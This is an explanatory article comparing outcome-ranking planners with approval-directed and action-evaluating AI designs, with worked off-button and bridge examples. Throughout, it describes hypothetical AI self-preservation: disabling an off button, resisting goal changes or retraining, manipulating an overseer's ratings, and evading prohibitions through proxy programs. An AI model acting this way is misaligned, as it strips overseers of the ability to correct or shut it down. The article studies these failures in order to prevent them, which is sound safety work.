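# Approval-directed and action-evaluating AI agents

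## Ranking outcomes and evaluating actions

Approval-directed and action-evaluating agents are two proposed kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) system that do not choose actions by their expected results alone. An approval-directed agent takes the action it predicts its overseer (the person, group or system whose ratings guide it) would rate highest. An action-evaluating agent chooses at least partly by features of the action itself, such as whether it is a lie or interferes with an off switch.

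AI safety researchers are interested in both designs because the best-known arguments that advanced AI would resist shutdown and gather resources are about a different kind of agent, one that ranks possible outcomes and picks the action that leads to the best one. If those arguments depend on the agent ranking outcomes, they might not apply to an agent that chooses actions in another way.

### How an outcome-ranking planner chooses

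In AI, an agent is any system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy specifies what it does in every situation. The textbook chapter *Decision Processes* writes a policy as a function π: S → A, from the states the agent may be in to the actions open to it. With two states and two actions, there are four possible policies. Each policy has an expected value in every state, which is the value the agent should expect to receive by following that policy from that state onward.

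A policy specifies what an agent does, but not how the agent chooses it. One agent might look up its actions in a table, another might copy a person, and a third might work out the consequences of each option before acting. This section is about the third kind, whose method comes from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking it keeps her dry but encumbered, which is worth 5 to her whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. Taking it therefore has an expected utility of 5, while leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. The decision depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order.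 If the same three outcomes are worth 4, 8 and 2 to her, her ranking of them is unchanged, but leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it has 4, so she should leave it.

An outcome-ranking planner is an agent that makes every choice in this way. It scores actions only by the value of the results it expects from them, and its rule is to choose the action *a* that maximises

$$\sum_s P(s \mid a)\,U(s)$$

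Here *s* ranges over the possible results, P(s | a) is the probability of a result given the action, and U(s) is the result's utility, a number for how good the agent considers it. The results follow the action and do not include the action itself. The rule does not make the agent selfish, since U can rank a gift to charity above a lavish dinner. U also does not need a term for the agent's own survival.

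### Why different goals favour the same means

The computer scientist Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteracted those tendencies, which he called drives. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) works through his standard example, a chess robot whose utility function rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot wins no games in a future where someone unplugs it, so that future scores very low and the planner favours actions that make it less likely. If that person seems likely to keep trying, permanently stopping them scores even higher.

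The same calculation gives the robot a reason to want more computing power, as well as money for chess books and tutors. Omohundro expects it to break into computers and rob banks to get them. It would also resist an engineer who wanted it to value checkers, because it would then play less chess. Nobody gave the robot a wish to live or to be rich, but it would develop both because they help it play chess.

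Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the general claim its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some intermediate goals raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He pairs this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. For example, a very capable system whose only goal was to count the grains of sand on Boracay would still have a use for computers and a reason to stay switched on.

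Giving an agent a small goal does not obviously limit its use of resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep spending resources to check that there are 32, and then to check its checks, as long as no other action has a higher expected utility.

Bostrom's version is more careful than the slogans based on it. The case for self-preservation applies to an agent whose goal extends some way into the future. Acquiring resources may not benefit an agent that lacks easy ways to get or use them, or that faces rivals of similar power. He also dislikes the word "drive", because it suggests an inner urge. He means good instrumental reasons, like those people have for filling in their tax returns even though they have no drive to do it.

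The argument relies on the planner valuing actions only for their results. In the formula, U takes *s* as its input, not *a*, so an action affects its own score only by changing the probabilities of different results. Two actions with the same probability distribution over results therefore get the same score, even if one consists of waiting and the other of deceiving an engineer. Omohundro observes that nothing in the chess utility function gives a negative weight to murder. The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes this feature an explicit premise of his shutdown theorem. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) presents it, the theorem concerns agents that care only about the results of tampering with their off button, not about whether they have tampered with it.

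One option is to keep the planner and repair its utility function, U, which is roughly what Omohundro recommends when he calls for cooperative goals and prosocial terms. But the planner will sacrifice anything U leaves out for any gain in what U contains. Approval-directed and action-evaluating designs instead change the rule for choosing actions.

Philosophers disagree about how strong the tendency is. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes an agent with randomly selected desires and finds that rationality biases it towards leaving less to chance, keeping its desires and having more choices later, but not towards survival or resources as such. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that an agent will not necessarily pursue power just because power would help it reach a goal, let alone pursue it to the point of catastrophe, because agents have other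 goals too. He notes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he still would not rob a bank.

### One choice under three rules

For example, an agent might have a task worth 10 and an off button that its operators can press. If the agent leaves the button alone, the operators will switch it off before it finishes with probability 0.3, in which case it achieves nothing. The agent can instead disable the button first, which removes the risk but takes time and effort worth 1.

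An outcome-ranking planner assigns a value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 to leaving the button alone and 10 − 1 = 9 to disabling it, so it disables the button.

The planner disables the button because doing so has the higher expected value, not out of malice towards the operators or fear of being off. Suppose the task is worth V, the chance of shutdown is p, and disabling the button reduces the value of the outcome by c. Leaving the button alone is then worth (1 − p)V and disabling it is worth V − c, so the planner disables it whenever pV is greater than c. Here V is 10, p is 0.3 and c is 1, so pV is 3 and the planner disables the button. If the operators put the button behind a locked door, raising c to 4, leaving it alone is worth 7 and disabling it is worth 6, so the planner leaves it alone. But if the task is worth 20, those values become 14 and 16, and the planner disables the button despite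 the door. Physical safeguards of this sort therefore won't deter the planner if the task is valuable enough.

The inequality also shows that the sceptics have a point when the detour loses more than it gains. Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would only delay the delivery, so this agent does not hoard. Much of the disagreement over instrumental convergence is about how often the gain will exceed the loss in the choices real systems face, and what else their utility functions contain. The button example fixes both by assumption so that the incentive is present, and one can then ask how an agent following a different rule would respond to it.

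An approval-directed agent predicts how its overseer would rate each action, on a scale from 0 to 1, and takes the action with the highest predicted rating, without computing 7 and 9. If it predicts a rating of 0.90 for leaving the button alone and 0.05 for disabling it, it leaves the button alone.

One simple type of action-evaluating agent excludes every action that disables an off button, then compares the results of the remaining actions. In this case, it excludes the action with an expected value of 9 without considering that value, and takes the only remaining action, which has an expected value of 7.

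| Rule of choice | Leave the button alone | Disable the button | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value of results | 7 | 9 | Disables it |
| Highest predicted rating | 0.90 | 0.05 | Leaves it alone |
| Disabling excluded, then highest expected value | 7 | Excluded | Leaves it alone |

The agents in the last two rows reach the same result in different ways. If the value of the task rises from 10 to 1,000, the planner's margin grows from 2 to 299. The approval-directed agent's two numbers don't change unless the overseer would think differently about a task that large, because the value of the task and the risk of shutdown affect the agent's choice only through his opinion. The agent that excludes disabling still uses both quantities in its calculations, and it chooses among permitted actions exactly as a planner would. It won't disable the button however high the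 stakes are, but this restraint doesn't extend to actions outside the exclusion.

By the planner's measure, both agents also give up 2 units of expected value each, and three times in ten the task will not get done. Someone who wants the off button to work will find this acceptable, because in those cases the operators pressed it, presumably for a reason.

### Where the incentive could go

Neither rule necessarily solves the problem. The 0.05 in the table is a forecast of the overseer's rating, and he may change his mind. If the agent is guided by the rating that is finally recorded, persuading the overseer or hiding the action's effects from him could raise that figure above 0.90, and the rule would then select disabling the button. This could also happen without manipulation. If the overseer judged actions purely by their results and accepted the planner's figures, he would honestly give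 disabling the button the higher rating, and the agent would have adopted his ranking of outcomes.

Exclusions have a different weakness, which is that an agent may find ways around them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the published transcript of a 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) considered a system whose designers gave it a revulsion to changing its own code. He predicted that the system would treat the revulsion as another problem to solve. It might build proxy agents to do the forbidden computing, or add a layer of software on top of itself and change that instead. By the same reasoning, an agent with an aversion to disabling its off button could write a second program to disable the button.

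The prediction is convincing if the rest of the system still ranks outcomes, because the forbidden result then keeps its high score and the revulsion is only an obstacle to reaching it. It is much less convincing for an agent that applies the exclusion to every choice, including the choice to write the second program. But that agent has to recognise the second program as a case of disabling the button, and someone must have defined that category broadly enough to include it.

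Developers train the neural network in a modern AI system instead of writing its rule of choice by hand. They repeatedly adjust the network so that rewarded behaviour becomes more common. If the reward is for results, and training includes choices like the one above, then disabling the button earns 9 on average and leaving it alone earns 7, whatever rule the developers hoped to instil. Training would then push the agent towards disabling the button, even if nobody wrote down a utility function.

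The planner has an incentive to disable its off button because plans that do so score higher in its calculations. The open question is whether the rules for approval-directed and action-evaluating agents remove that incentive or only move it into the rating, the rule or the training.

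## The view that agents should take the actions an overseer would approve

The computer scientist Paul Christiano proposed the approval-directed design in a December 2014 essay, *Approval directed agents*. At the time, most people thinking about AI safety assumed that advanced systems would pursue goals, and asked how to make those goals good. Christiano suspected that this focus had partly obscured the larger aim of safe and useful behaviour. He accepted that goal-directed systems might be unavoidable, but thought the question was still open.

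### Arthur and Hugh

The essay has two characters: Hugh, a human overseer, and Arthur, an AI agent. Before acting, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In symbols, Arthur picks the action *a* that maximises

$$\sum_r P(r \mid a)\,r$$

where r is a rating from 0 to 1 and P(r | a) is the probability, in Arthur's view, that Hugh would give that rating to *a*. The sum has the same shape as the planner's, but it averages Hugh's opinion of the action instead of the value of what follows from it.

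The ratings are mostly hypothetical. If Hugh had to examine every action, he might as well do the work himself, so Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate each one. Many such agents can then run at once while Hugh does something else. The imagined Hugh can also have advantages that the real one lacks, such as hours to think about a decision Arthur makes in a second, powerful computers, a staff of assistants and hindsight. He can also rate much smaller steps. In chess, he might rate each choice about which line of play to examine next, as well as the final move. If Arthur makes billions of these small choices a second, each based on what Hugh would approve after long thought, Christiano expects the whole system to be much smarter than Hugh.

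No other way of choosing actions would earn higher ratings from Hugh, but Arthur's choices aren't necessarily the best ones. In chess, Arthur would make the moves that Hugh considers good, which may not be the moves a good player would make. Since a decision has to look good to both of them, its quality can't exceed the ability of the weaker of the two. This requirement also makes the design attractive for safety, because Arthur won't carry out a brilliant plan that it expects Hugh to find alarming.

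### Three ways to define Hugh's approval

A programmer eventually has to write code that refers to "the rating Hugh would give". Christiano did not know how advanced AI would work, so he imagined three possible black boxes that do the difficult reasoning and asked how to build Arthur around each one.

The most convenient one can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. The programmer asks it to suppose that Hugh understands the situation, has a few hours to think, and must rate how good action *a* is on a scale from 0 to 1. The program repeats the question for every action and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Replacing Hugh with a wiser overseer only requires editing the question. A current language model will answer a question like this, but its answers may not closely match a real Hugh's.

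A box at the opposite extreme handles only perfectly precise statements, such as that a given algorithm returns output *y* on input *x*. It has no concept of Hugh or of thinking something over, so the programmer has to define Hugh's considered judgement as an algorithm. Christiano had written some definitions of this kind and was hesitant about them, but he found it promising that any progress was possible in so extreme a case. He expected real systems to fall between these two boxes, sharing some human concepts but not all.

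Christiano's hardest case is a box that only learns from labelled examples, with no definition of approval. At each step, Arthur takes the action with the highest predicted approval and records what it observes next. Hugh may then enter a rating for any action at any time step, and Arthur updates its predictions. A clever Arthur would eventually learn that "approval" means whatever number Hugh enters later. Christiano argued that Arthur would still not try to manipulate the number, because Arthur only predicts it, but he noted that the prediction depends partly on what Arthur itself will do. Someone other than Hugh might also enter ratings. Christiano considered the method promising but would not have used it where the stakes were high.

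Learning from examples is the closest of these to how developers now build AI systems, and Christiano moved towards it. In 2014 he doubted that searching through possible programs and keeping those that perform well could produce approval-directed agents. He later withdrew that conclusion in an added note, saying that such a search, or gradient descent (the standard way of training neural networks), could probably produce them.

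His follow-up essay, *Concrete approval-directed agents*, describes a version that he said a programmer could write immediately. It uses two learning systems, A and B. A proposes an action, and 99 times in 100 the program carries it out without review. Otherwise B inspects the proposal, and the action goes ahead unless B challenges it. If B does, a human operator scores both the proposal and the challenge +1 or −1, and the program asks A for a new action. The operator can use more agents of the same kind to help her judge. A's training uses only the proposals she reviews, so A is trained to choose as if she will review each one, even though she sees at most one in a hundred.

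Christiano acknowledged that this requires A to be nearly as good at explaining its actions as at choosing them. The operator and her AI assistants must also be able to judge the explanations, and A must not discover actions that corrupt the review itself. He called the demand for explanations "a tall order". Training a drone to fly by rewarding good flights is much easier than training it to explain to a person why a particular motor command was right. He had also dropped a safeguard from an earlier version, in which a slightly less intelligent system filtered everything A and B produced, after realising that A and B might communicate with the filter. He said this might be a bad omen of surprises to come.

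### Why approval might be safer than a goal

Christiano argues that approval-directed agents lock in very few design decisions. The builder of a goal-directed system has to get the goal right at the start, because a system with the wrong goal may never correct it, just as Omohundro's chess robot would resist an engineer who wanted it to value checkers. The same can be true of the system's starting beliefs, its attitude towards infinite quantities, and its decision theory (the rule it uses to turn beliefs and values into choices). Arthur doesn't need final answers to any of these questions. When something unforeseen happens, it does what Hugh would most approve of at that point. It also searches its own design for flaws if Hugh would like it to, and with his approval it can change how it reasons, how it decides, or who oversees it.

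This still leaves one large commitment, the definition of Hugh's considered judgement. Every later revision depends on it, including any revision of the definition itself. Christiano worried that a person who thought about a question for an enormous length of time might stop caring about the real world or become convinced that he was living in a simulation. He therefore preferred to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions, which is easier to predict and less likely to produce a strange answer.

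Christiano also argued that approval-directed agents "fail gracefully". If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur will do lazy work, and people will notice. By contrast, a planner with a slightly wrong goal will pursue it with all its ability and has a reason to hide the error from anyone who might fix it. Arthur's own mistakes should also be mild. Even a weak predictor can learn that Hugh tends to approve of actions that get Hugh candy and disapprove of actions that take control away from him. If Arthur has little idea what Hugh wants, Christiano expects it to be inert.

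In the off-button example, the predicted ratings were 0.90 and 0.05, so the agent would disable the button only if its errors totaled more than 0.85. The planner disabled it without making any error.

Hugh can guard against deeper misunderstandings by approving of the action "consult Hugh". Christiano suggested that in high-stakes settings Hugh should sometimes require this even when Arthur already knows the answer. Otherwise Arthur would ask only when it was unsure, and never when it was confident but wrong. He admitted an exception to graceful failure, which is that a mistake can persist if Hugh approves of actions that conceal it.

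Christiano's argument about scale starts from what Bostrom calls indirect normativity, specifying what is good by describing how to find out what is good. Applying this to outcomes would require an overseer who could, at least in principle, evaluate the entire future of the universe. Judging a simple agent's next action requires far less ability, so developers could begin with modest agents and ordinary overseers and improve both together. Arthur might advise Hugh on how to become a better overseer, or oversee its own more powerful successor. Christiano's later work on "amplification", in which people judge AI systems with the help of other AI systems, develops this idea. The approach depends on early overseers approving the handover to more capable ones and recognising which changes are improvements. Neither is obviously safe to assume, but both concern people's judgement of the next step,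 which is easier to check than their judgement of the distant future.

### Act-based agents

Christiano later grouped approval-directed agents with other systems he called act-based agents, a name he credited to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The group also includes imitators, which do what the user would tell them to do, and narrow value learners, which learn the user's short-term preferences. *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* contrasts narrow learners with ambitious ones, which learn what a person wants over the very long term. A narrow learner learns, for example, that the user is trying to schedule an appointment. An ambitious learner could continue the user's projects after the user's death and, if humanity disappeared, could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want.

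If the user needs to write to a colleague, the approval-directed agent sends the message she would rate highest, and the imitator sends the one she would have told it to send. The narrow learner works out that she wants to arrange a meeting this week and writes whatever serves that purpose. The three messages will usually be much the same.

All three rely on the user's preferences about what the agent should do next, but Christiano conceded that he couldn't say exactly which preferences those are. A chess player may want to castle, keep her bishop, win the game, earn respect for her research team by winning, and live a fulfilling life. These preferences range from the action itself to its distant results, with no clear dividing line, and she probably wants to castle because she wants to win.

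Christiano's main claim for the family is that it tolerates error. An agent with only the vaguest understanding of people can guess that a user would not approve of being killed, would not order it, and does not want it as a step towards anything else. He pictured the right behaviour as surrounded by a huge crater of good-enough behaviours. An agent that lands anywhere in the crater will ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating her, which will lead it towards the right behaviour over time.

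In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano applied the same reasoning to shutdown. A corrigible agent accepts correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people in charge. On his account, an act-based agent switches off when the overseer presses the button because the overseer prefers that. It needs neither new evidence that stopping is wise nor a finely balanced reward for stopping. Omohundro had treated systems with preferences about their own utility functions as a somewhat pathological exception to the drives he described. Christiano expected such systems to become the norm, because overseers have preferences about whether their agents resist modification.

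Christiano contrasted this with an agent that accepts correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term values and sees correction as useful. A slight difference in values would make that agent and its overseer adversaries. An act-based agent that understands its overseer imperfectly still knows that she would like it to understand her better, so it has a reason to improve. He compared act-based agents to walkers at the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble does little harm, and thought other researchers wrongly imagined them on a balance beam.

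### Yudkowsky's objection to the robustness claim

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that the approach would tolerate error so well. In Christiano's account of the objection, a system trained to predict people might conclude that they approve of whatever maximises expected utility, according to its own learned notion of utility. That notion could fit the training examples well and still differ from what people value. Eventually the highest-scoring action might be one that kills the user, and the system would predict that the user approves of it.

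The objection applies even if the predictor has made no errors so far. Suppose Hugh has rated a thousand ordinary actions and the learned notion of utility matches every rating. It could still be badly wrong about actions unlike those, and Hugh could not detect this from his ratings.

Christiano replied that predicting approval in this case would be an objectively bad prediction, one that any person would find comical. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about how hard it is for a machine to notice that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain. Yudkowsky suspected that this only seems easy to people because they are people. Christiano argued in *Corrigibility* that judging from a description of a plan whether it misleads someone is much easier than inventing a clever deception. He reasoned that a system able to invent such deceptions should also be able to recognize them, and that its predictions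 should improve as it gets smarter. He limited the argument to situations like those in training. For other situations he relied on adversarial training, in which developers look for cases where the predictor fails and train on them.

The two also argued about a thought experiment. Christiano imagined an AI system that safely follows short-term human orders, and a copy that consults a person only occasionally and otherwise predicts what she would have ordered. He claimed that the copy could fail catastrophically only if it made an inaccurate prediction or the original would also have failed. Yudkowsky (2015) answered that this seems true "so long as nothing goes wrong". For example, a person who has lived through the last 99 exchanges may behave differently from one whose part in them was simulated by the machine.

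Yudkowsky added a story about ten barrels that a person can see into and a machine can't. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth contains white balls, and the machine predicts "red" again. The mistake looks absurd to the person, but the guess was sensible given the machine's evidence. So even a good predictor may not easily catch an error that looks comical to people, and Yudkowsky took this as a reason to keep people involved.

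He also worried that an agent looking for the most highly rated action might find a proposal that would kill Hugh but that Hugh would mistakenly approve. Even a perfect model of Hugh would not prevent this, because the error would be in Hugh's judgement rather than the agent's prediction.

Ryan Carey, another AI safety researcher, raised a related point about how Arthur uses its predictions. If an agent picks from the sort of actions people normally take, small prediction errors will usually leave it close to acceptable behaviour. An agent that searches for the highest score will tend to find the cases where errors lead to unacceptable behaviour. As an invented example, suppose that one possible action in a million is disastrous but has a mistaken predicted rating of 0.95, while the best ordinary action has 0.90. An agent that compares ten actions at each choice will come across a disastrous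 one about once in 100,000 choices, while an agent that compares ten million will almost always find at least one and take it because of its higher rating.

The graceful-failure argument is therefore strongest for agents that compare a modest number of recognisable actions, and weaker for agents that search widely. Christiano could answer that Hugh may rate the search itself and disapprove of looking for actions that exploit his errors. The question would then be whether approval can govern the agent's internal reasoning. Christiano regarded the difficulty of learning human judgements as an empirical question. Yudkowsky's main concern was that experiments might not answer it in time, because simple systems could appear to learn the right concept when test problems closely resembled the training problems, and the important failure would come later.

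People provide some evidence that a capable mind can work in roughly this way, as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in March 2026 in *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics*. "IDA" is iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's programme for building such agents. Byrnes has never believed in IDA, but he wanted to keep the underlying idea. In his example, Alex admires a man named Hugh who prizes honesty, and takes pride in being honest himself. Alex would love to have Hugh's praise and could win it by tricking him. He doesn't, because he judges the plan by what he imagines Hugh would think of it now, and he imagines Hugh would be appalled.

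Byrnes's example makes the design harder to dismiss as purely theoretical, since this kind of pride sometimes guides intelligent people even when they expect nobody to find out. It is weaker evidence that the design would be reliable, because proud people also lie. Byrnes did not claim to have a plan for building AI this way. An AI system would need a learned stand-in for its overseer, and he left open what happens when the stand-in and the real person disagree, or when the agent has an idea the overseer could not understand.

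### How Hugh should rate: the bridge

Arthur's behaviour also depends on how Hugh assigns ratings. Christiano's basic advice was that Hugh should give higher ratings to actions he expects to have better consequences. In simple situations, Hugh can rate the best action 1 and every other action 0. If Arthur knows exactly how Hugh will rate each action, this amounts to Arthur following Hugh's instructions.

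The method goes wrong when Arthur is uncertain. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance the bridge will collapse and believes Hugh knows whether it will. Hugh will rate crossing 1 and a detour 0 if the bridge is sound, and the reverse if it is going to collapse. Crossing therefore has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses, accepting a 1% chance of disaster to avoid what may be a short delay.

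Christiano's remedy was for Hugh to rate crossing an unsafe bridge very badly and to take off only a little for excessive caution. For example, Hugh might rate a safe crossing 1, a fatal crossing 0, and the detour 0.995 whether or not the bridge is safe. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur now takes the detour.

| How Hugh rates | Action | If the bridge is sound (99%) | If it will collapse (1%) | Expected rating |
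|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action 1, others 0 | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Best action 1, others 0 | Detour | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| By size of consequences | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| By size of consequences | Detour | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

Under both methods, Hugh prefers crossing if the bridge is sound and the detour if it isn't. Only the sizes of his ratings have changed, as in the umbrella example, where new utilities reversed the walker's decision without changing her ranking. With a detour rating of *d* and a probability of collapse *p*, Arthur takes the detour when *d* is greater than 1 − *p*. A rating of 0.995 means Hugh considers the fatal crossing 200 times as bad as the delay. If he thought it only 50 times as bad, he would rate the detour 0.98 and Arthur would cross.

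The repair is to make the ratings reflect how large the consequences are. Christiano wrote that Hugh should "give ratings that reflect the utilities of possible outcomes", to the extent that he knows them. Arthur then averages those utilities over its own uncertainty, as a planner that ranks outcomes would, but with values that Hugh supplies.

Christiano also proposed that Hugh could rate actions by what Arthur knew when it chose. Hugh would then give crossing a high rating only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. Arthur would no longer have to do the averaging, but Hugh would have to find out that Arthur saw a 1% risk of death and decide for himself whether avoiding it is worth the delay. Christiano thought Hugh should probably use both methods.

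The problem arises because Hugh knows more than Arthur does, and Christiano's proposal widens that gap by giving the imagined Hugh extra time, computers and hindsight. Giving a 1 only to the best action also discourages Arthur from asking for help. If Hugh knows that the bridge is sound, he would give "stop and ask me" a 0, because crossing at once is better. If he instead gave asking a 0.998 whether or not the bridge was sound, Arthur would ask and find out whether it was.

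In the off-button example, Hugh would favour disabling the button if he rated actions only by whether the task got done. The predicted rating of 0.05 holds only if he objects to the disabling itself or counts his loss of control as a serious harm.

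## The view that agents should care about what they do, not only what results

An approval-directed agent must predict its overseer's opinion of every choice it makes. Other designs build restraint into the agent's own preferences, so that it leaves an off button alone without predicting what anyone would think. Byrnes argued for this approach in 2021. He said that preferences purely about the future state of the world conflict with accepting shutdown, so a corrigible agent needs some preferences of another kind.

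An agent with preferences purely about future states ranks plans by the state of the world after each plan is over, usually long after. People have many preferences that don't fit this description, such as wanting to hold a fork in the left hand or to tell others what is on their mind. Byrnes includes among these the wish to be able to switch off an AI system at any time, because it is about what happens along the way as well as the final outcome.

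He illustrated the difference with a restaurant customer who pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, pays another cent to swap back, and keeps going. She is wasting her money if she cares only about which pizza she ends up eating, but not if she enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen. The swaps alone don't show whether she is making a mistake.

Byrnes then sketched a corrigible version of an AI that makes paperclips. It scores each possible plan on how well it fits two ideas, "there will be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control". If the AI only wanted humans to end up in control, it could take power now and hand it back later. But that plan fits poorly with humans remaining in control, so it gets a low score.

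Byrnes has the AI still care about paperclips because he agrees with Yudkowsky that an agent with no long-term goals would be too weak for the most important work, such as inventing powerful technologies. He thinks an agent with both kinds of preference could do that work, since people have both kinds and have invented rocket engines. The agent would also have a reason to keep its concern for human control, because a plan to delete that concern would score badly on human control. Byrnes admitted, though, that the AI might delete it by accident.

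One reader objected that the part of the AI that makes effective plans would learn to fool the part that checks for human control. Byrnes replied with the example of Sally, who wants to save the rainforest. She judges plans by her own understanding of what saving it means, and she would turn down a machine that made her falsely believe she had succeeded. But Sally and her colleague Ahmed could both want to save the rainforest and still disagree about bizarre cases. An AI and its designers could likewise disagree about what counts as human control, and Byrnes left open how to deal with that.

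Another reader doubted the distinction because events can be recorded. An agent that cares about what happens during a plan could instead care about what a logbook will show years later, which is a fact about the future. Byrnes answered that if the agent can alter the logbook, it will, as a planner that ranks outcomes would. If nobody can alter the logbook, the agent's preference is really about the events, and the logbook is just a detail of how the designers built the agent.

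### Penalties and prohibitions

Byrnes's AI combines its two scores into a total, so its behaviour depends on how much weight human control gets. In the off-button example, suppose the agent subtracts a penalty *k* from the value of any plan in which it disables the button. Disabling the button is then worth 9 − *k* and leaving it alone is still worth 7, so the agent will not disable it if *k* is above 2.

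If the task is worth 1,000 instead of 10, leaving the button alone is worth 700 and disabling it is worth 999 − *k*, so the penalty *k* now has to exceed 299. In general, it has to exceed *pV* − *c*, where *p* is the chance of shutdown, *V* is the value of the task and *c* is the value lost by disabling the button. With a penalty of 50, the agent leaves the button alone until the task is worth more than 170. The agent estimates *V* itself, so an agent that greatly overrates its task will disable the button, and its operators would particularly want to stop such an agent.

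A strict prohibition, like the exclusion in the original off-button example, holds however valuable the task is. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, reach a similar rule by giving shutdown instructions "lexical priority" over the task. Their robot first compares plans by whether they respect the instruction, and considers the task only when plans tie. No task is valuable enough to make up for evading an order to shut down, and the robot prefers to stay on when a person tells it not to shut down.

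Absolute rules are harder to apply when the agent is unsure what its actions will do. A cleaning robot that moves a cabinet might have a one in a million chance of cutting the cable to its off button. If avoiding that has absolute priority, the robot has to choose whichever action carries the smallest risk to the cable, even if it gets no cleaning done. The designers could instead prohibit only actions with more than a 1% chance of disabling the button. But 200 actions that each carry a 0.9% chance would together have about an 84% chance of disabling it.

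A finite penalty handles small risks better than a prohibition does, because a 1% chance of disabling the button lowers the agent's expected utility by 1% of the penalty. However, the agent will still disable the button when the stakes are high enough. A prohibition forbids this regardless of the stakes, but it needs a further rule about risk.

### Whose violations count

The rule could instead give the agent the goal of minimizing the number of disabled off buttons. This goal can require the agent to disable an off button, even though it sounds like a more thorough version of the prohibition on doing so.

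Suppose another AI system is about to disable the off buttons on two machines. The agent can stop it, but must first disable its own button, or its operators will switch it off before it can act. Under the prohibition, the agent leaves its own button alone, while under the goal it disables the button because one disabled button is better than two. The goal applies the planner's rule to disabled buttons instead of paperclips.

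An agent that tries to minimize only its own violations may still commit one now to prevent more later. If the operators plan to retrain the agent tomorrow, and it expects the retrained version to disable two buttons, it can reduce its lifetime total by disabling one today to prevent the retraining. A prohibition avoids this problem only if it applies to the action the agent is choosing now, regardless of what the agent or anyone else will do later.

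An agent that cares about what it does, and not only about what results, will sometimes stand by while another system does something worse. But its operators don't have to rely on its forecasts. An agent that would disable its shutdown button to prevent two violations by other systems could be wrong about those violations, and someone who wants the button disabled could make them up.

The AI company Anthropic includes prohibitions in its 2026 constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. According to Fortune (2026), the models use the constitution's principles during training to criticise and revise their own answers. Anthropic says its "hard constraints" cover "high-stakes behaviors in which Claude should never engage". As worded, these constraints limit Claude's own acts and do not require it to bring about any particular result.

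Fortune gives the example that Claude must never give meaningful assistance with a bioweapons attack. Claude can always comply by refusing, however many attacks other people are planning. An agent whose goal was to minimise such attacks could instead help one group if that would expose two others. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) reports that Claude must not "kill or disempower" humanity, which also restricts Claude's own actions.

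These rules are an exception within the constitution, which mostly relies on broad principles and judgement. Anthropic includes them because fixed rules can make a model's behaviour more predictable and easier to test, but it includes only a few because a model may apply such rules badly in situations nobody anticipated.

### Ranked objectives

Some designs give an agent several safety objectives and rank them above its task. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives an agent five objectives, in order of priority: wait for a person's permission, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do its task. Nayebi proves that the best policy for such an agent meets the main requirements of corrigibility in a simple off-switch game, where the agent can act at once, wait for a person's decision, or shut itself down.

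The agent multiplies its score on each of the five objectives by a weight and adds the results. Finite weights can enforce a strict order because Nayebi assumes a limit on how much the task can be worth. For example, the task might be worth between −10 and 10, with weights of 43 for waiting, 30 for the off switch, 22 for truthfulness, 21 for caution and 1 for the task. An agent that acts without waiting loses 86 points, because its score for waiting falls from 1 to −1. It can't gain anything on the off switch, which would still work if it waited. At most, it could gain 44 points for truthfulness, 21 for caution and 20 for the task, a total of 85, so it waits.

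If the task could be worth 1,000, the possible gain from it would rise from 20 to 2,000, and the same weights would no longer guarantee that the agent waits. The designers would have to raise the weights, just as they had to raise the penalty in the off-button example. A finite penalty can therefore prevent an action as reliably as a prohibition, but only if the designers know the most the agent could ever think its task is worth.

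Nayebi's agent also relies on people more than an agent that follows a simple prohibition does, because it asks permission before every action. His proof counts any unapproved action as a failure, even a harmless one.

He extends the result to agents that have learned their objectives imperfectly. With the weights above, and the largest penalty for any irreversible action, the chance of failure in a single decision is at most 7/3 times the total error, so a total error of 0.03 points allows a failure rate of up to 7%. Larger weights leave more room for error, but they also magnify any mistake in the objectives they multiply.

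The error also has to stay small in every possible situation, including those unlike anything in training. Nayebi accepts this and describes what remains as the ordinary machine-learning problem of collecting enough data and generalising from it. His proof shows that the ranking works if the agent can recognise deception or irreversible harm wherever they occur, but it doesn't show whether training can give the agent that ability.

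### Can training produce a reliable aversion?

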